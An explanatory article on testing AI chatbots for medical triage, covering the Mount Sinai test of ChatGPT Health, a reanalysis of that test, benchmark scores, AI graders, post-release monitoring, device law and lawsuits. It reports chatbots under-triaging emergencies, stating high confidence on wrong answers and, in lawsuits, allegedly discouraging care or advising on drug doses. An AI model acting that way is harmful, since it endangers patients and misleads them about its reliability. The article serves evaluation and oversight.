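In February 2026, a few weeks after the first version of ChatGPT Health opened, *Nature Medicine* published an independent test of its triage, meaning its advice on how urgently to seek care. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* describes how Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at the New York health system created 60 scenarios across 21 specialties. Three physicians set the correct urgency for each, using guidelines from 56 medical societies. The team tested each scenario in 16 variants, for a total of 960 conversations. The variants changed the patient's race or gender, added a barrier such as lack of insurance, or included someone who played down the symptoms.

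ChatGPT Health under-triaged 51.6% of the emergencies, recommending less urgent care than the physicians thought necessary. In one asthma scenario, it identified early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised waiting. Healthcare Brew (2026) reports that it also advised 64% of the patients who needed only rest at home to do more, such as book an appointment. A banner for a suicide crisis line appeared in four of 14 scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, and Mount Sinai's researchers found that it appeared more reliably when the risk was lower.

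Each prompt in the test contained all the information about the patient and told ChatGPT Health to base its answer only on that message, so the test did not examine how the system uses connected records.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew that the result was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics, the company argued that it built the product for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. It also said that only a limited number of people had access while it worked on safety.

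Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, examined the released data and found that the 51.6% figure comes from the only four scenarios in which going to the emergency department immediately was the sole acceptable answer. Two described an asthma attack and two diabetic ketoacidosis. Across the 16 variants of each scenario, ChatGPT Health under-triaged 28 of 32 asthma cases but only 5 of 32 ketoacidosis cases. The figure doesn't include the stroke, meningitis and severe allergy patients it correctly sent to hospital.

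The original prompt also required ChatGPT Health to choose one of four letters and barred it from asking questions. To test the effect of such rules, Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the same scenarios without the 16 variants. They varied the wording of the question and the form of the answer.

| Question | Answer | Under-triage in the four emergency scenarios |
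|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | One of four letters, with an explanation | 17% |
| Original wording without the answer rules | Prose | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Prose | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter only | 21% |

The rate of under-triage tripled between the first and third rows, although the facts were the same each time. Every prose answer that counted as under-triage still recommended care within 24 to 48 hours. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically advised the patient to check their glucose and ketones, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. The AI raters placed this advice in the less urgent category because they were instructed to ignore contingency advice.

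Requiring a model to answer with an option letter can also make it look worse. On an asthma case the team wrote, three models chose emergency care in at most 6 of 25 runs when they had to give a letter, but in all 25 when they could answer in prose.

The 51.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT misses emergencies in ordinary use. But the weakness with asthma was not unique to ChatGPT Health. When the scenario gave symptoms without measurements, the six models chose emergency care in at most 4 of 12 runs, whatever the format. The physician who audited the answers considered same-day care acceptable for this patient, so part of the dispute is over how urgently the patient needed care. Conditional advice also depends on the patient following it, and someone who is short of breath may not type a second message. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend scripting the patient's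 replies in advance so that tests can include follow-up questions. They didn't do this themselves, and they tested the underlying models rather than the ChatGPT Health product.

### Results for later models

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, published in November 2026, reports a blinded test that used questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4.7% of all cases and 8% of high-risk ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash under-triaged 16% of high-risk cases, and Grok 4.1 under-triaged 22%. ChatGPT's 8% was four answers out of 50, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 19%. The scenarios and scoring also differed from those in the earlier test, so the drop from 51.6% doesn't measure how much ChatGPT improved.

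A model's stated confidence rarely helps identify its mistakes. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) asked each chatbot to rate its confidence. Of 1,665 ratings, 95.6% were "high", including those for all 23 emergencies that the chatbots under-triaged. A product that alerted a clinician only when the model reported lower confidence would not have flagged any of these 23 cases.

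### When an AI rater can stand in for a clinician

If two clinicians each score 100 cases, with four versions of the record and five runs per version, they make 4,000 assessments. At five minutes each, that takes more than 330 hours. Developers therefore have good reason to use AI raters for much of the work.

AI raters do best when clinicians have already written narrow criteria, such as whether an answer tells the patient to call an ambulance. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that when GPT-4.1 graded answers for the original HealthBench, it agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with one another.

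Google's experiment and DeLucia and colleagues' tests showed that AI raters are less reliable when they have to decide for themselves what is safe. An AI rater can also overlook the same problems as the model it scores, particularly if the same company trained both.

An AI rater can read an answer correctly and still mark it against a standard that a competent doctor would reject. In their audit, Fraile Navarro and colleagues took 15 answers on which their physician had disagreed with an AI rater or with the benchmark's standard. When asked only what each answer recommended, the physician agreed with at least one of the two AI raters every time. But when the physician was asked what the patient should have done, the choice fell within the benchmark's accepted range for only six answers.

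A reviewer could first have clinicians and the AI rater score the same few hundred answers, covering all four versions of the record. If they agree on a narrow criterion, the AI rater can take over scoring it. Clinicians should still check every answer the AI rater flags as dangerous, plus a random sample of the others to look for dangerous answers it missed.

### HealthBench Professional

OpenAI's own results look much better than those from the triage test. HealthBench Professional, its 2026 benchmark of clinical tasks, scores answers against criteria written by physicians. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version for individual health professionals, while physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*, from Becker's Physician Leadership, reports that about a third of the examples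 came from physicians trying to expose the models' weaknesses, and that OpenAI over-represented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5.

In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gave newer scores, adjusted for the length of the answers.

| Model | HealthBench Professional score |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.4% |
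| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.1% |

An answer loses marks for leaving out a useful detail as well as for a dangerous mistake, and the hard cases lower every score, so a score of 63.4% doesn't mean that 37% of answers were unsafe. A model that beats physicians on average could still have a serious weakness with one condition, such as asthma. The benchmark measures the general quality of answers to difficult questions, whereas the triage test counted one kind of dangerous error. OpenAI also wrote the benchmark, ran the tests and used GPT-5.4 to grade the Claude models, so a small lead over a competitor is weak evidence that its own model is better.

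The same GPT-5.4 model scored 48.1 outside ChatGPT for Clinicians, 11 points lower than inside it. The software around a model can apparently matter as much as the choice of model, so the reviewer should test the finished product.

OpenAI says physicians "extensively tested" Health in ChatGPT, which can use connected records, before its July launch, but its announcement includes no results. If OpenAI published the number of cases tested, the harmful answers and the errors in using the record, outsiders could judge the product for its advertised use.

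### Learning about harm after release

Even a good test can't cover every combination of illnesses, medicines and record errors. Hospitals and drug companies learn about rare harms partly from incident reports, but chatbots have no comparable system. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a 60-year-old man who replaced table salt with sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT and was hospitalised with paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors learned that he had used ChatGPT only after days of treatment, and they never saw the conversation.

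The lack of such records makes reassuring findings hard to interpret. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a review published in October 2026, found under-triage rates from 2% to 17.2% but no study reporting a serious adverse event caused by AI triage. Patients may have sought care anyway, or nobody may have connected a late diagnosis with the advice.

DeVerna and colleagues want users to have a right to retrieve their health conversations and show them to a clinician, and want authorities to collect and investigate reports as they do for medicines. For a product that reads patient records, a useful report would also include the model version and the record entries given to the model. Investigators could then tell whether the software failed to retrieve an allergy or the model received it but failed to use it. The system should also collect reports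 of near misses, such as a pharmacist stopping a patient from buying the wrong painkiller.

Companies can monitor conversations automatically. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the share of health responses flagged for a possible factual error fell by 71% in two months. OpenAI doesn't give the rate itself, so the fall could be from 10% to about 3% or from 0.1% to about 0.03%. The monitors look for factual errors, so they could miss advice that is factually correct but wrong for the patient.

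Outside researchers can study a system independently by using conversations that users donate, as Roy Chowdhury and Garimella did. Future studies could ask donors what they did next and, with their permission, check what happened to them. But donors are volunteers, so they may not represent all users, and the sample would leave out people who died after bad advice.

### Checks by age, illness and language

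Monitoring needs separate figures for people with many illnesses or medicines, the group for whom the model in the NHS study did worst. Suppose 5% of users take 15 or more medicines, and an update raises their rate of harmful answers from 2% to 6%. If everyone else's rate stays at 2%, the overall rate rises only to 2.2%, which a company could easily dismiss as chance.

Age and language also need separate checks. In the blinded test *Large language models for late-life depression*, ChatGPT underestimated the urgency of 10% of cases, Gemini 16% and the Chinese chatbot Doubao 22%. ChatGPT gave a complete response to only 12 of 30 crises. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* used symptom descriptions in Japanese and found that the model repeatedly failed to recommend urgent action despite clear warning signs. Neither study included matched cases with younger patients or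 in English, so the results don't show that age or language caused these failures. To test this, a reviewer could translate the same cases and, separately, change only the patient's age, after clinicians confirm that the right advice stays the same.

### Retesting after each change

A newer model can be better overall but worse at one task, as GPT-5.4 was at spotting conflicts with the record in Verily's experiment. Companies should therefore repeat the full test whenever they change the model, its instructions, the search software or the supplier of the records. Free and paid ChatGPT users can have different models, and each model needs its own test result.

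Each confirmed incident can become a test case to check whether the fix still works after the next update. Some cases should be kept secret from developers, who could otherwise tune the product to pass them. If harmful answers rise above a limit set in advance, the company can return to the previous model while it investigates.

### Medical device rules

DeVerna and colleagues say that consumer chatbots fall entirely outside the licensing, malpractice liability and device regulation that cover clinical care. This fairly describes current practice, but the law is less clear. In the United States, the EU and the UK, software can be a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment.

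**United States.** The 21st Century Cures Act exempts some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device, provided they can review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption doesn't cover advice to patients. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) loosened its guidance on clinicians' software and wellness products in January 2026, but it can't extend the exemption to patients because Congress set that limit in the statute. A chatbot for patients that calculates a dose of apixaban could therefore count as a medical device. OpenAI says that its health product isn't for diagnosis or treatment. That disclaimer supports its case but isn't decisive, because the FDA can also consider how a company designs and markets a product.

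In a 2017 case brought by the French industry group Snitem and Philips, the EU's highest court ruled that software is a medical device if its maker intends it to use a patient's data to detect contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses. A chatbot does much the same when it checks a patient's medicine list before answering a question about ibuprofen. Under the current Medical Device Regulation, software that informs treatment decisions usually needs an independent assessment before sale. The EU's AI Act adds duties for such devices. These were due to apply in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them.

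The UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, wrote in 2023 that a general-purpose language model is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims, but that one adapted for medical purposes probably is. A health feature that reads hospital records looks closer to the second kind. Great Britain still puts many medical programs in its lowest risk class, which lets makers certify them without outside assessment. Since June 2025, it has had stricter rules for monitoring devices in use and reporting serious incidents.

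Regulators in Europe and the UK haven't had to apply these rules to the main chatbots that connect to patient records, because the companies offer that feature only in the United States.

### What the lawsuits allege

Several people have sued OpenAI over medical advice from ChatGPT, and their claims assign responsibility in different ways. Scott Winters, a Florida pastor, alleges that ChatGPT attributed his symptoms to something else for weeks and talked him out of seeking care before he had a near-fatal blood clot in his lungs. He accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*, and of designing a defective product, according to FindLaw. OpenAI responds that ChatGPT is not a doctor.

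In another case, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that they, too, accuse OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence. A suit over a fatal overdose adds claims of negligence and failure to warn. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* reports that the suit alleges ChatGPT gave the user personalised suggestions about drugs and doses, contrary to OpenAI's own safety measures.

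Florida alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot gave users dangerous medical advice, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

These are allegations, and the plaintiffs would have to prove both what ChatGPT told the user and that the advice caused the harm. The unlicensed practice claim depends on whether software that gives individual advice is doing a doctor's job. The defective design claim depends instead on whether OpenAI could reasonably have made the product safer. Test results matter here because a company that found a dangerous fault before release and left it in place would struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen the harm.

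A connected record could strengthen a patient's legal case, because a company's argument that the patient never mentioned taking warfarin is much weaker if warfarin was in the model's context. If the record was wrong, the company might blame the hospital for supplying it or the patient for not correcting it during setup. If the AI was assisting a clinician, responsibility could fall on the clinician who followed the advice, the hospital that installed the software and the company that made it.

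Patients in the EU may soon find it easier to sue. A new Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was negligent. If the company defies a court order to disclose relevant evidence, the court can presume that the product was defective.
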